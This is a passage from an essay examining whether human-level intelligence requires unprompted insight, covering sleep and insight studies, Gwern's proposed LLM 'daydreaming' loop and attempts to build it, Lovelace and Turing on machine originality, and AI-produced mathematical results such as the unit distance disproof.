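Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments in a perceptual insight task*, tried to confirm the result with a similar nap and a different task. Ninety people learned to press one of two buttons according to the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving, which was often hard to see. Partway through, without any announcement, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the right button. After excluding people who had noticed this before the nap or whose brain recordings were poor, the researchers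 had 68 people left. The two studies gave very different results:

| Deepest state during the break | Found the number rule (Lacaux and colleagues) | Found the colour rule (Löwe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Löwe and colleagues had predicted that N1 would help and N2 would not, and found no support for either prediction. The difference in tasks might explain the conflict. The groups were also small, and in both studies people were grouped by how they happened to sleep, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. Löwe and colleagues cite further experiments in which sleep was no better than waking rest, including one with classical insight problems and magic tricks. It is therefore doubtful that any particular stage of sleep reliably produces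 insight.

There is much better evidence that people find hidden rules without being told to look. Because nobody told them to look, these discoveries come closer to meeting the insight requirement than solving the necklace problem does. However, Lacaux and colleagues had told people to find the answer as quickly as possible, and a shortcut helps with that. They had also planted the rule. The AI agents that discovered the jumping throw had less guidance, since they had no task and nobody had planted the trick.

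Four people in the Lacaux study found the number rule but didn't use it because they thought it would be cheating. Their speed alone would not have revealed the discovery. Measuring only performance could also miss an insight in a machine that notices something but has no reason to act on it.

### How stories of discovery mislead

Stories like Poincaré's make human insight seem more sudden, more reliable and less prompted than it probably is. One reason is survivorship bias. Suppose a hundred mathematicians each have a flash of certainty on a bus, and ten of them are right. Those ten may tell the story for years, while the other ninety find their mistakes and have no reason to mention them. Anyone who later collects such stories will find only the ten correct insights.

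Poincaré warned that the feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong without being any less vivid, especially with ideas that had come to him in bed when he was half asleep. Similarly, people in the diary studies at first rated ideas that came with an "aha" feeling as more important than their other ideas, by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.68 in the second. Months later, ratings of the "aha" ideas had fallen by about three quarters of a point more than ratings of the others, which removed most of the difference in one study and all of it in the other.

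People also tend to remember circumstances that make a good story, such as having an idea on the step of an omnibus rather than at a desk. But four fifths of the ideas in the diaries came while people were working or thinking about the problem.

Memory also distorts these accounts. Poincaré was writing 28 years after the event and may have forgotten an earlier hint. The prize documents confirm that he had the idea by the end of June 1880, but not that it came to him all at once or that nothing had prepared him for it. Even someone writing in a diary the same night might wrongly remember being stuck because the idea surprised them. Gable and colleagues considered this possibility and found that the link between mind wandering and getting unstuck remained after they allowed for "aha" feelings.

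Retelling can make an insight seem more unprompted than it was. Gable and colleagues introduce the omnibus story as the moment when the foundation of non-Euclidean geometry came to Poincaré, but that geometry was already about half a century old. He found a link between it and functions he had been studying for weeks. This was still impressive, but it depended far more on other people's work than founding the geometry would have.

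### From human insight to the requirement

To argue from the human case that general intelligence requires unprompted insight, one needs at least two premises. One is that people have original insights nobody asked for, and the other is that a mind without such insights would fall below the human level.

The first premise has some support. The incubation experiments don't help, because the researchers always supplied the problem. In the hidden-rule experiments, people made small discoveries that nobody had requested while doing an assigned task. The diaries are stronger evidence, since about a quarter of the ideas concerned new problems. Other people probably supplied some of those problems, but it would be very surprising if they supplied all of them. However, the participants were physicists and writers, whose jobs depend on having ideas, and the survey covered only ideas related to their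 work. The diaries therefore don't show how often other people have such ideas, or whether anyone has them in many fields.

The second premise has much less support. In the Lacaux study, 50 of the 103 people never found the number rule, even after 330 strings, and nobody would conclude that those 50 lacked human-level intelligence. One puzzle is a poor measure of insight, and the same people may have had excellent ideas elsewhere. But a supporter of the requirement can't claim that a human-level mind always notices what nobody has pointed out. The evidence shows at most that human minds sometimes do, and anyone who bases a requirement on it would have to specify how often is enough.

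The human studies also suggest a fairer way to test machines. Poincaré had made weeks of failed attempts before he got on the omnibus, and the physicists and writers had years of unfinished projects. Most of the idle AI agents in the experiments described earlier had only an unfamiliar folder or an empty memory. For a closer comparison, researchers could give an agent a field to work in, let it struggle with several problems over some weeks and keep its notes, and then leave it without a task. If it then raised a question nobody had given it, researchers could do what they can't do for Poincaré and check the notes to see where the question came from.

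## The proposal to give AI a daydreaming process

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast why language models had never made a discovery. The models had memorised much of what people have written, and Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Amodei replied that the models weren't skilled enough yet, though he thought they were close to being able to put such facts together. He said he didn't really have an answer for why their enormous knowledge hadn't already given them an advantage.

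Patel's question was about the models of 2023, and the AI discoveries of 2026 have made its premise outdated. But the question led to a concrete proposal for making a machine produce ideas that nobody asked for.

The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (February 2025), he was less sure and relayed Patel's view that nobody had given a good answer.

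That April, Patel raised the question again on the Dwarkesh Podcast with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His example was someone who noticed that the effects of magnesium deficiency on the brain resemble a migraine, and suggested magnesium supplements. Alexander answered that people mostly can't make such connections either. "Happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all come from an old root meaning something like luck, but English speakers who know all three words rarely notice until they read it in a dictionary.

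Patel countered with the example of David Anthony, a scholar who noticed that languages across India and Europe share words for "wheel" and "cart". Anthony inferred that these languages descend from the language of a single group, about a decade before there was genetic evidence. Alexander thought this had taken years of work, good rules of thumb and probably some luck. He imagined a program that would compare every combination of words and record the similar ones, but he expected there to be too many combinations for it to handle. Kokotajlo added that hardly anyone had seriously tried to build such a program, and that training a model to predict text does little to reward looking for connections of this kind.

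### The daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern proposed a program much like the one Alexander had imagined. Gwern thinks models lack two things that human researchers have. One is continual learning. Gwern compares a model's fixed weights to amnesia, and knows of nobody in history who made a major discovery while unable to form new memories.

The other is continual thinking, which the brain keeps up even during sleep. Gwern suspects that the brain constantly searches memory in the background and that this search produces the thoughts people have when their minds wander, from brilliant ideas to the pun that you can buy kohl at Kohl's. The idea for the essay came to Gwern that way, while Gwern was working on the aesthetics of video games.

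Gwern doesn't claim to know how the brain does this, and offers the daydreaming loop as an example of what an answer might look like:

1. Software picks two items at random from a store of facts and earlier ideas.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as a hypothesis, an analogy or a research question.
3. A critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
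4. If the scores are high enough, the software adds the result to the store, and developers may also train the model on it. Otherwise the software throws it away.
5. The loop starts again, whenever there is computing power to spare.

The fourth step supplies the continual learning. It also means the loop needs to combine only two items at a time. Suppose a good idea depends on facts A, B and C. If A and B are interesting together, the software stores the result, and a later round can combine it with C. The loop would miss an idea if no two of its three facts were interesting together, but Gwern thinks such ideas may be too rare to matter. Each stored result can also pair with everything else in the store, so the search is hard to exhaust.

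The loop can work only if judging an idea is easier than having one. This difference is called the generator-verifier gap, and Gwern illustrates it with puns, which are easier to laugh at than to make. If the gap is large enough, a model that rarely has good ideas could still recognise the few it has.

Almost all random pairs produce nothing useful, so the loop is expensive. Gwern guesses from the human example that daydreaming would cost at most about 20 times as much as the ordinary work. The same passage says a good solution might cost about a hundred times as much per task, so both numbers are rough guesses. Few customers would pay even 20 times the price for an occasional insight. Gwern therefore expects companies to run daydreaming systems themselves and use the results to train small, cheap models. Rivals often copy a model by asking it many questions and training on its answers, but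 they couldn't easily copy these ideas because they wouldn't know what to ask.

### What one good idea might cost

The cost of the loop depends heavily on how good the critic is. In the following example, all of the starting figures are assumptions.

A store of one million notes contains 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 500 billion. Suppose it costs a tenth of a cent to generate an idea from a pair, and one pair in ten million leads to a valuable idea. The loop would then spend an average of $10,000 for each valuable idea. Trying all 500 billion pairs would cost $500 million and produce about 50,000 valuable ideas, which would be well worth the money if some were medical treatments.

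Suppose the critic never rejects a valuable idea but passes 1% of the worthless ones. For each valuable idea, it would also pass about 100,000 worthless ones. An expert who could dismiss each of them in a minute would need nearly 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year. At $60 an hour, checking would cost $100,000, ten times as much as generating the ideas.

Leaving out the expert would make things worse, because the loop stores whatever the critic passes. After 100 million pairs, the loop would have added ten good ideas and about a million worthless ones to the store. Half the store would then be worthless, and about three quarters of new pairs would include at least one worthless item.

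A second critic helps if it makes different mistakes. If it also passes 1% of worthless ideas, but independently of the first, only 1,000 remain for each find. If it shares the first critic's weaknesses and passes half of what the first passed, 50,000 remain. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may well be closer to the second case.

The generator-verifier gap also varies between fields. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof almost without error, so the cost of a discovery might stay close to $10,000. In medicine, it may take only a moment to think of magnesium as a migraine treatment, but finding out whether it works takes a clinical trial.

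### People who have built one

Before Gwern's essay, Boris Smus wrote a script that picked two of his notes at random and asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to connect them. The results were often nonsensical and sometimes funny.

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes an attempt with better models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. When given two random ideas, the models tended to link them vaguely. For example, they might connect fungal networks with touch screens by suggesting a touch screen that exploits the "networked nature" of fungi, without a workable explanation of what that would be.

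Even collecting random facts, the first step of the loop, was difficult. When Goedecke repeatedly asked for a random fact, the models returned the same small set, so he had to ask for twenty at a time in one discipline after another. He also couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in fields he didn't know. The system did better when he limited it to ideas about mechanisms and gave it a specific problem from a field he knew well, producing a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. But the loop's ideas were supposed to be unprompted, and he gave up much of that by choosing the problem.

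The anonymous project *Daydream // Residue* follows Gwern's design more closely. On a schedule, its software samples saved notes, feeds and its own earlier output, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. The project publishes only what passes a separate evaluation, and most runs produce nothing. In ten days of May 2026 it published 18 short pieces, with titles such as "Address Is Not Identity". These pieces show that the loop can run without requests, but a short essay on an analogy is far from a discovery.

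Another developer, zby, tested in *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline* whether models from before mid-2025 could reinvent the daydreaming loop. Two models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote essays that described a generator, a critic and a feedback loop between them. But zby chose the concepts for the models to combine, and other model runs scored the essays. Choosing the right concepts may have been the hardest part, and zby did it already knowing the answer.

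Some research systems imitate sleep to improve models' memory. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a model generates practice texts called "dreams". It keeps those most likely to improve its performance, plus a few random ones for variety, and trains on them. In tests, this helped the model keep old knowledge while it learned new things, so the method addresses Gwern's first gap. *SCM* (2026) describes a memory program that links stored facts by moving at random from one to another, for instance from a user's job in healthcare to a love of hiking. However, its benchmark covers only facts the user has stated, so it doesn't test whether the new links are any good.

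In another post, Goedecke raises the broader objection that big ideas may come less from reflection than from trying things in the world. Archimedes supposedly had his insight after getting into a bath. Mathematics is the obvious exception, but Goedecke noted that models hadn't produced interesting results there either at the time. They since have, so his objection now applies mainly to fields that depend on experiments. In those fields, people could run the experiments that a daydreaming loop proposed, as they could for Bengio's Predictor.

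### A model that runs on its own output

None of these projects measured where a system's new ideas come from. Ono Filho tried to do so in *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), using base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The paper appeared in August, with a corrected version in October.

Each run began with a single sentence, such as one about a baker who gets a different count of the loaves every morning. The software then made the model continue for 4,500 tokens and prevented it from ending the text. The model had no task, and after the first sentence its only input was its own output, unless the experiment added something. Ono Filho compared 24 conditions, using the same ten opening sentences for each and the same model for most.

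The original design imitated theories of human creativity. It had a monitor that watched for significant moments, a judge, a way of forgetting old text and a way of returning to earlier themes. Ono Filho then took it apart to find out which components mattered. Claude Opus 5 read short passages of the output and scored them from 0 to 10 for how surprising they were, how well they connected distant parts of the text, and how coherent they were. These are the averages for the main model:

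| Condition | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model continues alone | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Plus a penalty for repeating recent words | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Plus the penalty and a new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Full original design | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

Left alone, the model soon got stuck in loops, and one run repeated "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens. The penalty stopped these loops. Most of the remaining improvement came from interruptions, in which the software inserted the start of a sentence on another subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". The elaborate components added no detectable improvement on this model.

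Further controls tested which interruptions raised the surprise score. With a break every 300 tokens, a new subject gave a score of 2.90. An empty paragraph break gave 1.47, no better than the penalty alone, and the words "And so, as before," gave 1.08. When the software inserted a new subject and also removed everything except the opening sentence from the model's input, the score rose to 3.75. So the model needed new material from outside to produce anything surprising. Continuing to generate text was not enough, and the model could score well without its earlier text in the input.

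But the table exaggerates the effect. The software rotated through the same four interruptions, and the model came to repeat what it had written after each one the last time. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens, so it often mistook old text for a surprising new connection. When Ono Filho counted only fresh passages, interruptions raised surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points over the penalty alone, and connection by 0.7 to 0.9 instead of 2.4. In a replication with ten new opening sentences and predictions written down in advance, surprise rose by 0.82 on fresh text (confidence interval 0.03 to 1.44). The effect is probably real but may be small.

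A model gave all of these scores. A second model, Kimi K2.6, ranked the main conditions similarly. Three people who rated 63 passages also found the interrupted text more surprising, but they found it less coherent than uninterrupted text with the penalty. Those passages could include the inserted sentences, so these ratings don't confirm the corrected figures.

Despite these improvements, no condition scored above 2.5 on any measure when the judge read whole texts. With interruptions every 150 tokens, the text kept starting over, so its surprise score was 0.10, compared with 1.40 for the penalty alone.

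One test relevant to the daydreaming loop used Claude Opus 5 as a critic during the run. When it judged what the model had just written to be good, it cancelled the next interruption so that the idea could develop. It did so in 40 of 300 checks, and the results were no better than with interruptions at fixed intervals. Unlike the critic in Gwern's proposal, however, it did not store good ideas to combine later.

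The other test had an objective measure of success. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to fit them into as few bins as possible. Ono Filho had the model write rules for choosing a bin. When a comment suggesting a new angle interrupted it every 300 tokens, the model wrote 5.1 different working rules per run, compared with 1.8 without interruptions, but its best rule was no better. So a loop that tries more ideas doesn't necessarily find a better one. The model was fairly small, with 30 billion weights, and the experiment didn't build on the best rules from one round to the next, a step Gwern expects to provide much of the benefit.

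### Artificial dreams and random pairs

*ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) is closer to Gwern's design because it separates having ideas from judging them. It has four stages. In the "wake" stage, a model answers a prompt about two concepts, with no randomness in its choice of tokens. In the "dream" stage, a model answers the same prompt with a lot of randomness. A judge then looks for a new idea in the dream answer and states it in one sentence. In the "rewake" stage, the first model turns that sentence into a coherent answer.

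GPT-5.2 scored the answers for novelty from 1 to 5. The gains were largest for the concepts of time and space. For the periodic table and tarot cards, 11 of the 19 model combinations improved significantly. There was little or no gain for non-repeating tile patterns and traditional crafts, perhaps because the ordinary answers already scored highly.

One dream about time and space contained the word "pulley". The judge extracted the idea that time acts as a pulley, the model expanded it into a speculative account of spacetime, and the novelty score rose from 3 to 5. Nothing in the process tested whether the metaphor explains anything, and the ideas weren't unprompted, because a person supplied the concepts of time and space. Still, the experiment suggests that generating wild ideas first and selecting from them later can produce answers that another model rates as more unusual.

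Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of random pairing, the loop's central step. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, they asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products. Half of the ideas had to borrow a property from a random source, such as a backpack feature inspired by a cactus. The other half started from a need the product didn't meet. About 900 people then rated the 2,800 ideas without knowing who or what had produced them.

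The random source raised people's average originality from 2.57 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. The models' ideas were more original than people's on average, but the random source didn't improve them overall. Only the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, benefited, and only when the source and product were far apart in meaning. They gained 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 on the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that models reach fairly remote ideas on their own, so only a very remote source helps.

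This partly supports Gwern's suspicion that the most far-fetched connections might be the important ones. But across all the ideas, originality and feasibility had a strong negative correlation (−0.74), and raters wanted to invest in ideas mainly because they were useful. A critic that gives too much weight to novelty would therefore tend to keep impractical ideas. For example, one participant's pickle-inspired desk, which smelled of vinegar and released juice when squeezed, scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

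A daydreaming loop could still succeed with an average gain close to zero, because it needs only a few excellent ideas among millions. But the result does mean that random pairing doesn't generally produce better ideas, and that the loop would depend mostly on the critic to find the good ones. The experiment also used models from 2025 and earlier, and tested ideas for consumer products rather than science.

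### Whether a short program can meet the requirement

One person can build a daydreaming loop, as Goedecke did. If someone attached one to an oracle that had only ever answered questions and left it running, the resulting ideas would be unprompted in the sense that seemed reasonable earlier, because nobody would have asked for a particular idea or named a topic.

If this loop counts as initiation, then that part of the insight requirement is easy to meet. The loop doesn't make the oracle any better at thinking, so it would be strange if adding such a short program raised a machine to human-level intelligence. If the loop doesn't count, supporters of the requirement have to explain what is still missing. It isn't enough that a programmer wrote the loop, since people don't choose or design their own mind wandering either. If supporters answer that the machine has no goals of its own, or that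 its ideas are poor, then they are requiring more than initiation.

Supporters can fairly reply that they want the loop to produce good ideas and don't value initiation for its own sake. A machine that starts itself every morning and draws a useless connection between fungi and touch screens doesn't meet that requirement. The evidence so far fits this reply, since the builders could easily make their loops start but had trouble getting anything valuable out of them.

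But the reply makes the requirement for unprompted insight harder to separate from the ability to answer questions. In the loop, the software gives a model two items and asks what connects them. If the model has an insight, it could have had the same one had a person asked about those two items. The critic also answers a question when it judges how good an idea is. Choosing the items is the only step that isn't answering a question, and the software chooses them at random.

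A supporter could object that people don't have good ideas by trying ten million random pairs. As Alexander said, human discoverers have rules of thumb that bring mostly plausible candidates to mind. One could therefore require a machine to pick promising combinations from the start, which a random loop can't do. But that would require skill in choosing questions, which a machine could have whether or not it was prompted.

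## Originality on request

The insight requirement includes originality, so it matters whether an answer to a request can be original. People can plainly produce original work on request. Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel because a pope commissioned it, and Poincaré found his link to non-Euclidean geometry while working on an entry for a prize. It is less clear whether a machine's answer ever contains anything that people didn't put there.

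### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a suitable form. But the originality would presumably belong to whoever worked out the rules.

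A timer wouldn't answer this objection. An engine that started itself every morning would still be carrying out its instructions.

Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him. He thought people who found this impossible wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a set of rules also knows everything that follows from them. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out the best opening move just by reading them.

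Surprise is weak evidence of originality, because the result of a long multiplication can also surprise someone. Turing's point about learning goes further. He proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Such a machine would do things that nobody had known how to order it to do. Critics might reply that its ideas came from its teachers, but Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

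Turing also compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside sets off a few reactions, which die away. Above that size, the reactions multiply. Turing suggested that most minds are below the critical size, so an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds respond with a whole theory. In this comparison, something outside always starts the process, and originality depends on how much the mind produces in response.

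### New to one mind or new to everyone

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of originality. An idea is psychologically original if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically original if nobody has had it before. A child who notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and wonders whether adding up odd numbers always gives a square, has had a psychologically original idea, but not a historically original one, because the ancient Greeks had it first. Neither definition depends on whether a teacher asked the child to look for a pattern.

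An idea that is new to everyone must also be new to whoever thought of it. This helps in judging whether a language model's idea is original, because nobody can fully search its training data. When o3 proposed a negative pheromone for ant algorithms, nobody could rule out that the idea was in its training data. A result that no person had ever reached could not have been there, although the ideas it builds on might have been.

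Boden also described three ways of being creative: combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing set of rules allows, and changing the rules. Calling an idea a recombination therefore doesn't show that it is unoriginal. Similarly, Goedecke argues in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that humans also get new ideas by reshuffling old ones, so doing the same can't disqualify a model.

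### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test in 2001. A machine passes if it meets these conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output isn't the result of a hardware fault, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
- Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced the output.

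Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a program called Brutus that wrote short stories about betrayal. The stories could look creative, but Brutus failed the Lovelace Test because its builders knew exactly how it assembled them.

The third condition made sense for programs that people wrote line by line. For a large neural network, the result depends on what counts as an explanation. If the designer has to trace an answer through billions of weights, a model passes by correctly naming the capital of France, because nobody can yet fully explain how it does that. If a general description of training and token prediction is enough, no model will ever pass. The test also doesn't require the output to be good. And if researchers learned to read networks better, a model could go from passing to failing even though its output stayed the same.

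In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed Lovelace 2.0 as a replacement for the Lovelace Test. A human judge asks the machine for a particular kind of work, such as a story, that meets conditions the judge chooses, and then decides whether the result meets them. The machine's score is how difficult the requests become before it fails. The test therefore measures creativity only by how the machine responds to requests.

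### The record before and after 2026

For a long time the sceptics didn't need a test, because there was so little original work to explain. In February 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any area of science, despite having memorised more than any human could. He had a reasonable case, though people could quibble over small counterexamples.

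In May 2026 a model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, and in July another found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. The count rose from about three a year between 2015 and 2025, none of them solved with AI, to 13 in 2026, all solved with AI.

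Wyeth's claim is therefore out of date. But a list of results doesn't show what the models contributed to them. The unit distance problem is a good case to examine, because nine mathematicians read the proof and each wrote an opinion of it.

### How a model beat the square grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a more common distance became 1. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². It has 32 at distance √1105, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 therefore gives about 16n pairs.

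The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Multiplying it by another prime of the right kind would double the number of neighbours again, but it would also lengthen the distance, so the grid would have to be much bigger. Because of this trade-off, Erdős's method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

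OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that do. For infinitely many values of n, they have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI had tested a general-purpose model, without extra software to search through proof strategies, on a collection of Erdős's problems, including this one. Alon, Bloom and colleagues report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation using another OpenAI tool. The sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look" appears in the model's written reasoning, after a suggestion that the best arrangements might be enormously complicated in algebraic terms and that this complication might itself be a source of counterexamples.

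The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers; for example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each such prime doubles the number of neighbours because it gives a choice between two factors. A number field is a richer system of the same kind, in which one ordinary prime can split into many factors, giving many choices. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model kept the set of primes fixed and used an endless sequence of increasingly rich number fields.

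To see why this helps, suppose, using invented figures, that each step to a richer field doubles the number of neighbours each point has and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. After f steps there are n = 1000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours. Since 2 is about 1000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours. The total number of neighbouring pairs is then roughly n^1.1, and the exponent stays the same as n grows.

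Each point in the construction has many coordinates, each of which is a point in the plane. Keeping only one coordinate of each point projects the arrangement onto the plane. This preserves the unit distances because the relevant differences between points have length 1 in every coordinate. The method also requires that certain other quantities grow no faster than the number of choices, and number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build sequences of fields that meet this requirement.

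### New idea or recombination?

Nearly every ingredient was already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace one central step to an idea that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used on a different problem. Others had applied the same sequences of fields to error-correcting codes and sphere packing, but nobody had used them to count distances in the plane.

An expert might have missed this for a good reason. Sawin worked out that repeating Erdős's method in a single richer number field gives exactly the same answer as before, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using families of fields whose complexity stayed bounded. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

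The nine disagree about how impressive the idea is. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom's surprise faded a little when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and a little more when he saw that it generalised Erdős's construction in a way that looks natural in hindsight. He adds that it gives geometers no powerful new tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if somebody had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But she also says nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

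Timothy Gowers offers a way to make the disagreement more precise. He would measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, he suggests hints along these lines:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Try a sequence of ever richer number fields, but keep the primes small.

An expert without a hint can always try every possibility. If the hints amount to k bits, there are 2^k possibilities to try, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k plus the time it takes to fill in the rest. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand attempts, and thirty bits about a billion. A hint also counts for more if experts would have thought it unlikely to be right. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

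Gowers guesses that the series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, which drew on several surprising ideas. He calls this wild speculation. If he is right, the model's idea was original but not very far from what experts already knew. On this measure, originality is a matter of degree, for people as well as models. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

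The model may have found the individual steps more easily than a person would. Wood notes that when a mathematician fails to cite a closely related paper, colleagues assume that the author didn't know it and had the idea independently. They can't assume this of a model that has trained on the literature. So the individual steps may not have been psychologically original, but the connection between them was, because nobody had made it before.

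### Discoveries that came without an explanation

The later results of 2026 show that a machine can find something new without giving anyone the understanding that an insight involves.

The Jacobian conjecture said that if a rule uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and is reversible close to every point, then it is reversible as a whole. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked a counterexample that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced on 20 July. Alpöge credited his colleague Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The counterexample is reversible close to every point, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody given that result can tell which of the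 three it came from.

Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with a page of arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 unwanted terms had to cancel at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the counterexample.

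Mathematicians found a geometric explanation afterwards. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can come from three such pairs, depending on which factor was the linear one, so the cubic alone doesn't determine the pair. But someone who already knows the pair approximately can recover it, because a small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly. The multiplication is therefore reversible among nearby pairs but not overall. The difficulty is choosing which pairs to allow so that together they form a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice does this, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why.

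The Riemann hypothesis is a much more extreme case. It says that the zeros of a certain function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Jarred Sumner, an employee who wasn't a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. In its first recorded attempt, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's arguments.

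The model still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. It did this by combining a recent line of research with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Before writing up the result, copies of the model downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it.

Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly encouragement, in variants of "keep going". The paper, which lists Claude as its author, gives him a larger role, saying that he posed the problem and guided the investigation. Sumner wasn't a mathematician, so on either account he is very unlikely to have supplied the mathematics. He also hadn't asked for a better percentage.

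Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, but three months later Alpöge and Claude had one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge divides the credit. He writes that he set the two of them on the path of combining two quite different ideas that had already worked in a simplified setting, and guided them to the right full-scale version. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

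Alpöge gives one example for specialists. A known proof of a similar theorem, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting the same zero several times, and there is no obvious way to do that with whole numbers. The collaboration looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X the chain should have √X links, so that it lengthens as the sum does. Alpöge expected that line to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He works for Anthropic, so he has a reason to praise Claude, but he was also giving away credit for the most famous result of his career.

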